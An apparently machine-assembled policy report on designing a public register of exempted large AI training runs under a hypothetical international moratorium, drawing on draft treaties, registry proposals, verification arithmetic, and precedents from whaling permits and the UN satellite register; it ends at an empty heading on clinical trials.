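# Minimum public data fields for a register of exempted frontier AI training runs

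## What is a register of exempted training runs, and does one exist?

A register of exempted training runs would be a public list of the large artificial intelligence (AI) training runs that governments had allowed during an international ban on such runs. Each run would have one entry made up of fields, which are single items of information such as the developer's name, the start date or the amount of computing power. Neither the register nor the ban exists. A small number of draft agreements and policy papers set out in some detail what developers should tell governments, but they contain much less about what anyone else should see.

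A moratorium here is an agreed ban on training AI models above a stated amount of computation. An exemption is permission for a named training run that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. Drafters allow exemptions because a flat ban would also stop work that few people object to, such as training a model to read medical scans. But a developer can also use an exemption as cover for training a different or larger model. A public register would list the exempted runs, so that other governments, journalists, researchers and the developer's own staff could compare each entry with what they see for themselves.

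### Training runs and the counting of operations

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer passes examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Developers normally start with pre-training on a large, general body of data, then use post-training to adapt the model to particular tasks or ways of behaving. A training run is any one such process. It can start from scratch or from an existing model, called the parent model.

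The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Policy papers use Nvidia's H100 chip as a yardstick. It performs just under 10^15 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit number format. A site as fast as 10,000 H100s has a capacity of 10,000 H100-equivalents, whatever chips it uses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

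Advocates of regulating computation admit that it is a second-best choice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what the finished system can do. But nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training, and by the time a developer can measure them, the dangerous model may already exist. Computation is easier to define and measure, and a developer can estimate it in advance. Large amounts of it also require thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

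The measure's weakness is that better algorithms get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is above the 10^25 mark that GPT-4 was the first to pass. Their draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and lets officials lower the limits.

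### Thresholds and carve-outs in the MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Their November 2025 paper includes a complete example treaty with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring.

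Article IV of the draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Developers must report a run above 10^22 to the technical body and get approval before it starts, but below that level they need to do neither. The training limit is deliberately low. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are free to download, and no treaty could recall them. The lower limit for post-training is meant to stop people from improving them substantially, so the draft counts all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. A company that used 4 × 10^23 FLOP to further train an old open model would therefore break the moratorium, even though it stayed well under 10^24.

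The draft also requires governments to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, on assumptions that the authors call realistic but optimistic. At the same rate per chip, a site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in about 28 hours. Knowing where the chips are is therefore enough to rule out a forbidden run on a small cluster, but ruling one out at a large data centre also requires knowing what the chips are being used for.

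Article IV ends with the carve-outs, which the technical body may authorise for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. Any member of the Executive Council may veto a carve-out. A carve-out can let a run exceed the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight, or give a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval. Only the first is an exemption in the sense used here, because runs in the lower range are legal without a carve-out.

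The clause is a thin basis for a register. It authorises activities rather than individual runs, so one authorisation for medical technology might cover a single run or twenty. It sets no upper limit on the size of an authorised run, and the category of other safe activities is not limited by subject. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and leave much of the detail to later annexes. A register with one entry per run would require the technical body to settle at least two of these points, by naming each run and stating a compute ceiling, the most FLOP that the run may use.

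Article IV of the treaty draft published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same thresholds and examples of carve-outs as Scher and colleagues' text, but it requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for a carve-out. It also lets an ordinary run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, whereas Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

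### Who would see the declarations

Suppose a hospital group obtained a carve-out to train a model on medical images with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. Under the 2025 paper, its government would first have to give the technical body all the training code, supervised access to all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would check the code on the spot and could withhold approval or demand changes. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model). It would also share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments, so that each could use its own means to verify compliance.

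So the two leading powers would know a great deal about this run. Article IV has no provision for telling the other member states, although the Executive Council may give sensitive information to governments it invites to its deliberations. The public would learn nothing. The paper's May 2026 text still has this rule. MIRI's *Summary*, from the same month, has the same thresholds and the same approval by both countries' inspectors. Under the *Summary*, the detailed results of the technical body's own tests of new models would be secret by default, and the Director-General could release them only if that seemed necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

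The book's treaty draft, as it stood in February 2026, allows even less disclosure. Its agency, the ISIA, shares nothing about declared runs with anyone unless it concludes that a run violates the treaty, in which case it must give all member states enough information to judge for themselves. States might declare more candidly to an agency that keeps their information confidential. But if the agency's staff overlook an abuse, or are pressured to overlook it, no other government has the information that would reveal the mistake. The duty to report also covers only runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't apply to a run with a carve-out above 10^24. Article IV puts such a run under "ISIA oversight" without defining the term.

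Scher and colleagues use the word "register" for a list of chip clusters, not training runs. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would give the technical body a list of its clusters, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. It too would go only to the technical body. For the declaration of sensitive sites, they cite START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose parties exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

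Someone who learned of a very large training run during the moratorium could not look up whether it was exempt or illegal. This is an inference from these provisions, not a published finding. Under the MIRI draft, a member government could still make a formal inquiry, which the other side must answer within five days, or request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. A journalist or an engineer at the data centre could do neither, and would not know whether there was anything to report.

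### What other proposals would collect

Outside the moratorium drafts, several authors have listed what developers of the largest models should disclose. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised at the 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training and to be open about how they did it. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose national databases of the most capable models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, makes the legal case for a similar registry, which she first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. She also co-wrote *AI Model Registries*, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the two works' agreement on confidentiality should not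 count as two independent judgements.

| Proposal | When the developer reports | What the developer reports | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Before training | Expected start and end dates; expected FLOP; description of the pre-training data; expected capability and risk level; plan for monitoring during training; location, owner, energy source and capacity of the cluster; security measures; who will evaluate the model, with what resources and how much time | The public or the home government, depending on the item |
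| McKernon and colleagues | Before deployment, with a review twice a year | Details of the developer; whether the model is open; number of parameters; computation for training, retraining and post-training; amount, type and origin of the data; outline of the architecture; hardware; security standards; evaluation methods and results; functions; monitoring after release | Approved officials; the public can check only whether a model is on the registry |
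| Hadfield | On seeking to deploy in the country | Computation, quantity of data and number of parameters; nature and sources of the data; tests of behaviour and safety; known capabilities and risks | The government only, though buyers must verify that a model is registered |

Belfield's list is the closest to what a register of exempted runs would need, because the developer reports before training begins. Under either registry, a company could train a model and keep it for internal use without ever making an entry. That may be tolerable for a regulator of products, but a moratorium forbids the training itself, even if no one outside the company ever uses the model.

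Belfield also explains how declared facts can be checked against one another. Developers know roughly how much data and computation a given level of capability requires, from regularities called scaling laws. The declared dates, FLOP, dataset size and expected capability should therefore be in proportion, and a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions. This only tests whether a declaration is internally consistent, so a developer who invented all four figures carefully could pass. A cross-check, which compares a registered claim with something an outsider observes independently, is harder to fake.

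Belfield is more willing than the others to consider full publication, but he mostly doesn't reach a verdict. Publishing dates and FLOP would give schools, job centres and evaluators time to prepare, but companies may regard this information as commercially sensitive because rivals could infer release plans and costs from it. He doesn't say how to balance the two. He is firmer on security measures, and would give the details to the home government and only an assurance of sufficient protection to the public. He would share full details of the site only with trusted governments wherever publication raised the risk of attack. However, he doubts that secrecy will last, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier training run and its purpose will therefore be obvious.

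McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything confidential because published locations could attract saboteurs or thieves, test results could help people misuse a model, and figures on size and computation could spur rivals to race. They add that a private registry meets less resistance from companies and is quicker to set up. Hadfield's reason is that her registry is meant to let the state see what companies are building. She treats public transparency as a separate aim that other laws can pursue in parallel.

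Both positions make sense when the government is the regulator and the company is the party that might misbehave. Under an international moratorium, the government may itself bend the rules by granting a favoured developer an undeserved exemption. A registry that only that government can read offers no protection against this. None of these authors was designing for that situation, so their case for confidentiality applies only partly, mainly where publication would help thieves, saboteurs or competitors.

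### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the computation developers may use for training, so there are no exempted runs to register.

Calls for a ban are easy to find. Scher and colleagues mention a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* presents another appeal, mostly from organisations. In October 2026, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a commentary carried by Mint that a worldwide pause is feasible and could last a decade or more. They propose halting production of chips that can train models while allowing chips that can only run approved ones. Their proposal includes a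 form of exemption, internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. They do not specify what researchers would declare, or to whom the work would be transparent.

Any slowdown by the companies so far has been voluntary. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on controlling the pace of AI development and announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he also argued that only law can secure general compliance, and set out five principles for American legislation, one of which would have companies assess risks before each new training run as well as before release. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded by proposing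 flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. None of this amounts to a moratorium, and both companies remain free to change course.

The closest governments have come to a common public record is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration of 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in standard formats and gather them in a common public repository. Governments also plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers. Participants included leaders from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, as well as the US Treasury secretary. ABC Color does not list China, without which the MIRI draft would not work, among the participants.

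*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Paris Call, and that the French safety group CeSIA has complained that the text lacks teeth. The French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The planned repository would hold the results of tests on models, with no commitment to record the training runs that produced those models. A developer could therefore submit every requested result without disclosing where or when it trained a model, or how much computation it used.

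## What abuses should the register expose, and to whom?

A register can expose an abuse only if the abuse makes an entry disagree with something an outsider can see. The choice of fields therefore depends on which abuses matter and who is likely to be looking. The table below describes seven abuses in general terms, with the discrepancy each would leave. The list is inferred from the MIRI draft's carve-outs and is not a published finding.

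### Abuses and the discrepancies they leave

| Abuse | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the ceiling | The run uses more computation than the registered ceiling allows |
| Dividing one run into several | Several entries, each within its ceiling, turn out to describe stages of the same model |
| Using an exempt site for an unregistered run | The site is busy outside the registered dates, or busier than the registered run can explain |
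| Drifting from the stated purpose | The training data, the staff or the finished model do not fit the registered purpose |
| Renewing without end | The end date keeps moving, or new entries continue old ones |
| Putting the trained model to a forbidden use | The model, or something built on it, turns up in a product or organisation that the exemption did not cover |
| Granting exemptions to favoured firms | A few developers hold most of the exemptions, with no difference in their projects to explain it |

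Most of these discrepancies are between an entry and the world outside the register, but a reader could notice divided runs, endless renewals and favouritism by comparing entries. Suppose the hospital group from the earlier example obtained three exemptions, each with a ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and used them to train one model in three stages. Each entry would be in order, but the model would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A reader could work out the total only if each later entry named the earlier model as its parent. Similarly, a reader could count an exemption's renewals only if old versions of the entry stayed public.

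Favouritism is harder to establish from the register alone. If one company held half of all exemptions, readers would not know whether its competitors had applied and failed or had never applied. Favouritism also differs in who is responsible, because the body that grants the exemption takes part in the abuse. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists the influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and expects that influence to make states more reluctant to accept international verification.

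The list of abuses leaves out runs at hidden sites, because they have no exemption to abuse and no register entry to contradict. The register could still help expose them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that would monitor AI chips and produce trustworthy records of training runs. States could use these records to check that every publicly available model corresponds to a reported run, and a model without one would be evidence of secret training. Outsiders could do a weaker version of this check with a public register, but they would have to rely on developers to say which run produced which model. Neither check would catch a model that its owner keeps private. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give large disinformation operations and unsafe internal research as examples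 of uses that nobody would discover by examining public products.

### Three kinds of observer

Some governments have satellites and intelligence services, and can compare the registered site and dates with images, intercepted communications and reports from informants. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, member states are to use these means to check on one another, and may not interfere with each other's efforts or deliberately hide activities. Images show whether a data centre exists much better than they show what it is doing. A government that sees a large, busy site also needs to know what the developer declared before it can tell whether anything is wrong. A public entry would give every government this information, not only the two that receive declarations under the draft.

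Journalists, researchers and campaign groups can use commercial satellite images, planning records, company accounts, job advertisements, scientific papers and the released models themselves. Baker and colleagues discuss several similar methods, including studying news reports, social media posts and suppliers' statements. They also suggest simple plausibility checks, for example on a large AI company that claims to spend a billion dollars' worth of computation on weather simulations. They class all of these as supplements because each is either narrow in scope or easy to evade, but they add that evasion can itself create a risk of exposure. A government that built a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, and the company's staff could then reveal the project.

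Employees know the most. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4 (leaving out Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Different staff would notice different things:

- Researchers and engineers could tell that the developer had given a false account of a model's origin or test results.
- The people who manage a cluster could notice an undeclared run on it.
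- Builders, maintenance workers, suppliers, and finance and legal staff could know about an undeclared site.

An employee may also hold evidence without realising it. A technician who sees a large job running in June has no reason to find it odd unless she knows that the developer declared an end date in April. Baker and colleagues would let employees read the relevant declarations in private. In one version, the employee reads them on a supervised computer while representatives of the employer and the inspectors stay in the room but cannot see the screen. This protects the employer's secrets and makes intimidation harder, but the employer has to cooperate and someone has to decide which staff to invite. Baker and colleagues note that inviting every employee of a large supplier would be impractical, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000. A public register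 would let any of these employees check the basic facts at home.

Employees are not a dependable safeguard, however. A determined government could carry out the abuse with a small, loyal and closely watched group, and automation may reduce the number of people who need to know. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers against dismissal and prosecution, cancels non-disclosure agreements that would silence them and offers them asylum. But Article X gives these protections only to people who provide evidence to the coalition or a member government, so an engineer who reports a discrepancy to a newspaper would not be covered.

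### Verification value

Verification value is how much a cross-check on a field should change an outsider's belief that someone is abusing the exemption. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if there is abuse divided by the probability of the same result if the run is honest. The outsider multiplies the odds of abuse by this ratio:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

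As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks 2% of exempted runs involve abuse, and that comparing the registered dates with satellite images produces a mismatch in 60% of abuses and 5% of honest runs. A mismatch then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12, which raises the odds of abuse from 1:49 to 12:49, a probability of about 20%. If there is no mismatch, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, and the probability of abuse falls to about 0.9%.

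In an illustrative set of 1,000 exempted runs, 20 would involve abuse, and 12 of those would show a mismatch. Of the 980 honest runs, 49 would also show one. An outsider who investigated all 61 mismatches would find an honest developer about four times out of five.

A mismatch of this strength justifies asking a question but not making an accusation. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses, starting with a request for clarification, then moving to focused investigations, more intrusive tests, and finally temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. Journalists and campaign groups could take only the mildest of these steps themselves.

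The probability of a false alarm matters as much as the probability of catching an abuse. If honest runs produced a mismatch 30% of the time, perhaps because most sites also do other work, the ratio would be 2 and a mismatch would raise the suspicion only from 2% to about 4%. A second check can partly make up for this. In the original example, a second mismatch with a ratio of 12 would raise the suspicion from 20% to about 75%, provided the two checks were independent. Two conclusions from the same satellite image are not independent, so an observer who counted both would be overconfident.

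Some fields can't be checked against other evidence, such as a promise made before training that the developer will not use the model for military purposes. Honest developers and those planning to break the promise are both almost certain to make it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a suspicion of 2% stays at about 2%. The ratio is not exactly 1, because a few dishonest developers might hesitate to put a lie on record. A leaked document might later contradict the promise, but until then the field takes up space in the entry and may reassure readers for no good reason.

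The ratio depends on the observer as well as the field. A stated purpose of medical imaging has a ratio near 1 for someone looking at satellite images, because a data centre looks the same from above whatever data it processes. The same field could have a very high ratio for an engineer who works with the training data.

The example also assumes that abusers would behave the same way whatever the register contains, which they wouldn't. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator chooses the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. A register therefore gains less from a third way to check dates than from a first way to check something outsiders cannot yet check. This rule is only approximate, because a violator could combine several small violations.

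### Whether inspection makes publication redundant

If inspectors can read a developer's code and test its model, they do not need a public entry to tell them what the run is for. Baker and colleagues provide the most detailed version of such a system. Owners and users of large clusters would confidentially declare what they own and how they use it, including model weights, training data and code. Inspectors would then establish four things:

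- The declared work happened as described.
- It complied with the rules.
- The known clusters did no large-scale work that their owners had not declared.
- There were no large hidden clusters.

The six layers in the paper's subtitle are largely independent ways of verifying compliance. Three use technology: security features built into AI chips, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three use people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. Inspectors would protect secrets by running their tests on equipment that both sides trust, and the tests could report as little as a yes or a no.

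In this system, the public learns nothing. Public disclosure of models and their training computation appears in the paper only as an example of a rule that an agreement might impose, separate from the six layers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose something similar for data centres, which would keep a registry of what their chips had done. Inspectors would re-run part of the declared work at a trusted site and check that too little chip time was left for a forbidden run. Such a registry would be much more informative than a public entry could be, and far too sensitive to publish. An inspector who has it would gain almost nothing from published dates and a ceiling.

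One answer is that the inspection system does not exist. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress, and that the human layers could start sooner but it was unclear how reliable they would be. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024, although they thought physical access to data centres could often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues also designed their methods for larger runs, with thousands of chips running for several months. At half their rated speed, 2,000 H100s would need two months to perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but less than 12 days to pass the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24. By this arithmetic, which is in neither paper, an exempted run the size of the hospital group's could be too small for the system to catch reliably.

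This answer would be less convincing if the technology matured and inspectors lowered their threshold. The more lasting answer is that states outside the inspecting body, employees and the public cannot judge the inspectors. They do not see the confidential declarations, and a published verdict of compliance gives them nothing to compare with their own observations. Baker and colleagues propose ways for the inspected side to protect itself from the inspectors, such as examining a sample of the inspectors' measuring devices. These measures protect secrets, but would not reveal an agreement between the two sides to overlook something.

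Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on stronger ones, because the United States would have every reason to expose Chinese cheating and vice versa. That is persuasive when a violation gives one power an advantage over the other, but not when the two exchange favours, each letting the other's preferred company have an undeserved exemption. Under the MIRI draft, either could veto the other's carve-out, but neither has to. A third country that suspected such a deal could request a challenge inspection, but Scher and colleagues require the Executive Council's consensus first. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, each can prevent an inspection on its own territory.

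The size of the gap depends on how much an outsider trusts the inspectors. Suppose that inspectors who do their job catch 90% of abuses and never accuse an honest developer. An outsider who trusts them completely would lower a suspicion of 2% to about 0.2% after a clean inspection. A public mismatch with a ratio of 12 would then raise it to only about 2.4%, close to where it started. Another outsider might think there is a 30% chance that the inspectors would ignore an abuse. This person's suspicion would fall only to about 0.8% after the inspection, and the same mismatch would raise it to about 8%. The figures are again invented, but they show that public fields are useful mainly to people who don't trust the inspectors.

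An alternative to publication is to give more governments confidential access. This would address the complaint of excluded states and reveal less than publication. But it would do little for employees, who would still need an invitation to see what their employer had declared, or for citizens who suspect their own government of favouring a company. A larger inspecting body is harder to corrupt as a whole but more likely to include someone who passes on commercial secrets.

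The reply is therefore strong for favouritism and endless renewal, because those abuses may involve the officials who run the system and outsiders need only a few plain facts to notice them. It is fairly strong for unregistered runs at exempt sites, because employees can recognise one if they know what the developer declared. It is also stronger for military data centres, where Barnett expects states to resist inspection, although a government that keeps inspectors out may also refuse to publish an entry. It is weak for exceeding the ceiling or drifting from the stated purpose when competent inspectors are present, since they can examine the code and data directly and outsiders can only guess. Well-founded public suspicion would not open a site under the MIRI draft, but it could lead a member government to make a formal inquiry, or make refusing an inspection more embarrassing.

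## Which entries in earlier registers exposed abuse?

No register of exempted training runs exists, so the evidence has to come from other registers. McKernon and colleagues compare their proposed registry of AI models with US registers of drugs, medical devices and dangerous pathogens, and with the European register of chemicals, which covers any substance a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. These registers mainly inform regulators that have powers of their own. US inspectors, for example, confirm what laboratories disclose about the pathogens they hold. The registers therefore provide little evidence of what an outsider can do with an entry.

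Five other registers are more useful for this question. The registers for scientific whaling and the pesticide methyl bromide recorded exemptions from international bans. The UN register of satellites and the public registers of clinical trials cover activities that are legal without an exemption, but researchers have checked thousands of satellite entries and hundreds of trial entries against other evidence. The European Union's AI Act provides for a register of AI systems whose providers consider them exempt from its strictest rules, but that register is too new to have a track record.

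### Permits for scientific whaling

The International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. But Article VIII of the whaling convention lets any government give its own nationals a special permit to kill whales for scientific research. The government sets the number of whales, and these catches are exempt from the rest of the convention. The government must report each permit to the Commission but does not need its consent.

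Paragraph 30 of the International Whaling Commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019) requires governments to submit each proposed permit before issuing it, early enough for the Commission's Scientific Committee to comment. The proposal should specify:

- the objectives of the research;
- the number, sex, size and stock (the population they belong to) of the whales;
- opportunities for scientists from other countries to take part;
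- the possible effect on the conservation of the stock.

Japan withdrew its objection to the ban in 1986 and began a research programme called JARPA the following season. Its ships killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. In November 2005, before the Scientific Committee had completed its final review of JARPA, Japan launched a successor, JARPA II, and roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales. Australia challenged JARPA II at the International Court of Justice in 2010, arguing that it was not scientific research and therefore broke the ban.

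In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The court therefore judged Japan's numbers against Japan's own description of its objectives. It declined to define science, and its decision did not depend on the motives of individual officials.

One comparison was between the targets in Japan's research plan and the catches.

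| Species | Annual target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06; about 450 a year on average; 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50, after a two-year trial phase with a target of 10 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50, after a two-year trial phase with a target of zero | None |

Japan stayed within its limits but caught far fewer whales than it said it needed. When the International Court of Justice considered why, Japan blamed sabotage by anti-whaling activists, a fire on its main ship, the ship's inability to haul larger whales aboard, and a request from the Commission's chair to spare humpbacks. The Court accepted that sabotage might have reduced some catches, but noted that Japan had caught only 505 and 551 minke whales in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described.

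Japan hurt its case more with its other answer, that the research could still succeed with fewer whales if it ran longer or accepted less precise results. If so, the Court reasoned, it was doubtful that the programme had ever needed 850 a year. Japan had also kept the same objectives and targets in its permits, including the 50 humpbacks it was not catching. The Court thought this supported Australia's claim that Japan had chosen the target for non-scientific reasons.

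The research plan was also inconsistent. According to the plan, researchers needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a given change in the age at which the animals mature, yet the target for each species was 50. The plan gave little explanation of the choices behind each minke whale sample size, and those choices consistently led to a total of about 850. Experts called by both countries agreed that this part of the plan was not transparent.

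The Court also noted that Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from the research. The papers did not address the programme's objectives, and together they used data from only nine whales. The programme had no end date, and the Court thought a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate.

The judges ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. By thirteen votes to three, they also found that Japan had complied with paragraph 30, since its research plan contained all the required information. A complete entry therefore did not show that the programme deserved its exemption. The number of whales and the objectives exposed the problem only when the Court compared them with catches, publications and the detailed calculations in the plan. The conservation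 field played no part in the Court's conclusion, and the field on foreign scientists added only a little to a wider criticism that the programme cooperated too little with other researchers.

The comparison was slow to have an effect, as JARPA II had been running for more than eight years when the Court ruled. Japan then designed a successor, NEWREP-A, with the criticisms in mind. According to the Fisheries Agency of Japan, it would last 12 years, with intermediate targets and a review after six. In a 2014 resolution quoted in Southern Fried Science's *Wailing about whaling*, the Commission also asked its Scientific Committee to compare target sample sizes with actual catches in future. At a later meeting, the Commission declared that governments would need its approval for research whaling. But The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* reports that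 the Commission had no enforcement powers, and that Japan was still taking some 300 whales a year.

The comparison with AI training fails mainly because outsiders can count dead whales but not floating-point operations. Neither side in the whaling case disputed the catches, whereas the developer's own compute total may be the only one. A shortfall would also be weaker evidence of abuse, because a developer can have good reasons to stop a training run at half its compute ceiling, for instance if the model has stopped improving. The whaling case would be a better guide if the developer then reported complete success and applied for the same ceiling again, because the developer would have shown that the purpose did not need that much computation.

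### Satellites on the UN register

The satellite register comes closer to the public list that an AI moratorium would need, because anyone can read it. Article III of the United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* requires full and open access. Under Article IV, the state that registers an object must provide the following as soon as practicable:

- the name of the launching state or states;
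- a designator or registration number;
- the date and place of launch;
- the basic orbital parameters, which are the time taken for one orbit, the tilt of the orbit relative to the equator, and its highest and lowest points;
- the general function of the object.

Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects and transparency of space*, compared entries in the UN register of space objects with the US military's tracking catalogue, published information and sightings by astronomers. They call the requirement to state an object's general function the most abused part of the Registration Convention. In August 2013 the United States launched a photographic reconnaissance satellite and told the UN its function was practical applications "such as weather or communications", wording it generally uses for its intelligence satellites. The Soviet Union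 described its military satellites as investigating the upper atmosphere and outer space. Russia now writes that such satellites carry out assignments for its Ministry of Defence, which is more honest but no more detailed. China called a military reconnaissance satellite a "remote sensing" satellite.

Some governments have been more open. France registered its Elisa satellites, which intercept electronic signals, as listening microsatellites. The *UK Registry of Space Objects* (2021) lists the function of Skynet-1A, launched in 1969, as military communications. States that file vague entries therefore do so by choice, and the convention does nothing to discourage them. It has no standard list of functions, and the UN seems to have no authority to question what a state submits. Jakhu and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which registered a satellite in January 2013 as a means of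 surveying crops, forests and natural disasters. The UN recorded the entry, apparently without inquiry, although other states could have argued that the launch broke Security Council resolutions.

The orbital parameters have been much more useful. States supplied them for 92% of the registered satellites in the study, and for most of these the figures agreed very well with US tracking data. Independent tracking also revealed plain mistakes. Some entries for US military satellites appeared to be in nautical miles instead of kilometres, and in others the compilers had forgotten to subtract the radius of the Earth. An orbit also gives some indication of the missions a satellite could perform, which partly makes up for a vague description of its function.

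Even so, the United States could register a true but misleading orbit, because the convention does not specify which moment the parameters must describe. The US entry for a classified satellite called USA 197 gave an orbit between 918 and 36,319 kilometres above the Earth. The satellite had briefly been in that orbit while still attached to its rocket, but within hours the rocket released it into a quite different one. Jakhu and colleagues found that this was standard practice for classified US payloads. An AI developer could do something similar with a figure for computing power if the register did not specify when, and at what stage of the run, to measure it.

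Most missing entries were probably not attempts at concealment. Of 7,113 payloads launched up to the end of 2014, states had registered 6,728, or 94.6%, by July 2017. The researchers set aside 59 recent launches as late and looked into why the other 326 were missing. They judged that states had probably left out only 17 of these on purpose, or about one in twenty, including two Soviet tests of space weapons, a Chinese military satellite and a rumoured secret American one. They attributed 71 to accidental omission. Another 51 were missing because each state or organisation involved had left registration to another, and 55 belonged to states that were not taking part in the system at the time.

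McDowell's *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* later extended the count to launches up to the end of 2016 and found 469 of 7,575 payloads without an entry. The UN's figures suggest that coverage has fallen since. In 2023, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) counted 15,550 registered satellites out of almost 17,000 launched, or about 91%. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* put the share at about 88% by July 2025, and UNOOSA put it at 85% by February 2026. The researchers and the UN do not count exactly the same things, so the trend is clearer within the UN's figures than when they are compared with the researchers' figures.

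Late entries are also a problem. States usually register a satellite one to two years after launch, but they took ten years or longer to register about 140 satellites. The United States took 24 years to register the secret satellite USA 72, and the entry omitted its orbit. An AI training run may last three months, so an entry published a year after the run would reach employees and satellite analysts when there was nothing left to observe.

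The satellite register is a limited guide to AI for two reasons. First, anyone with a good enough telescope can measure a satellite's orbit, and amateur astronomers do, but nobody can measure the computation inside a data centre from the street. The orbit field, which works best for satellites, therefore has no exact equivalent for AI. Second, military satellites are legal, so a state that hides a satellite's function to protect a secret does not lose permission to launch if the truth emerges. A developer who misdescribed an exempted run would have more to lose, and so a stronger reason to make the other fields fit the false description.

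### Registered and published results of clinical trials

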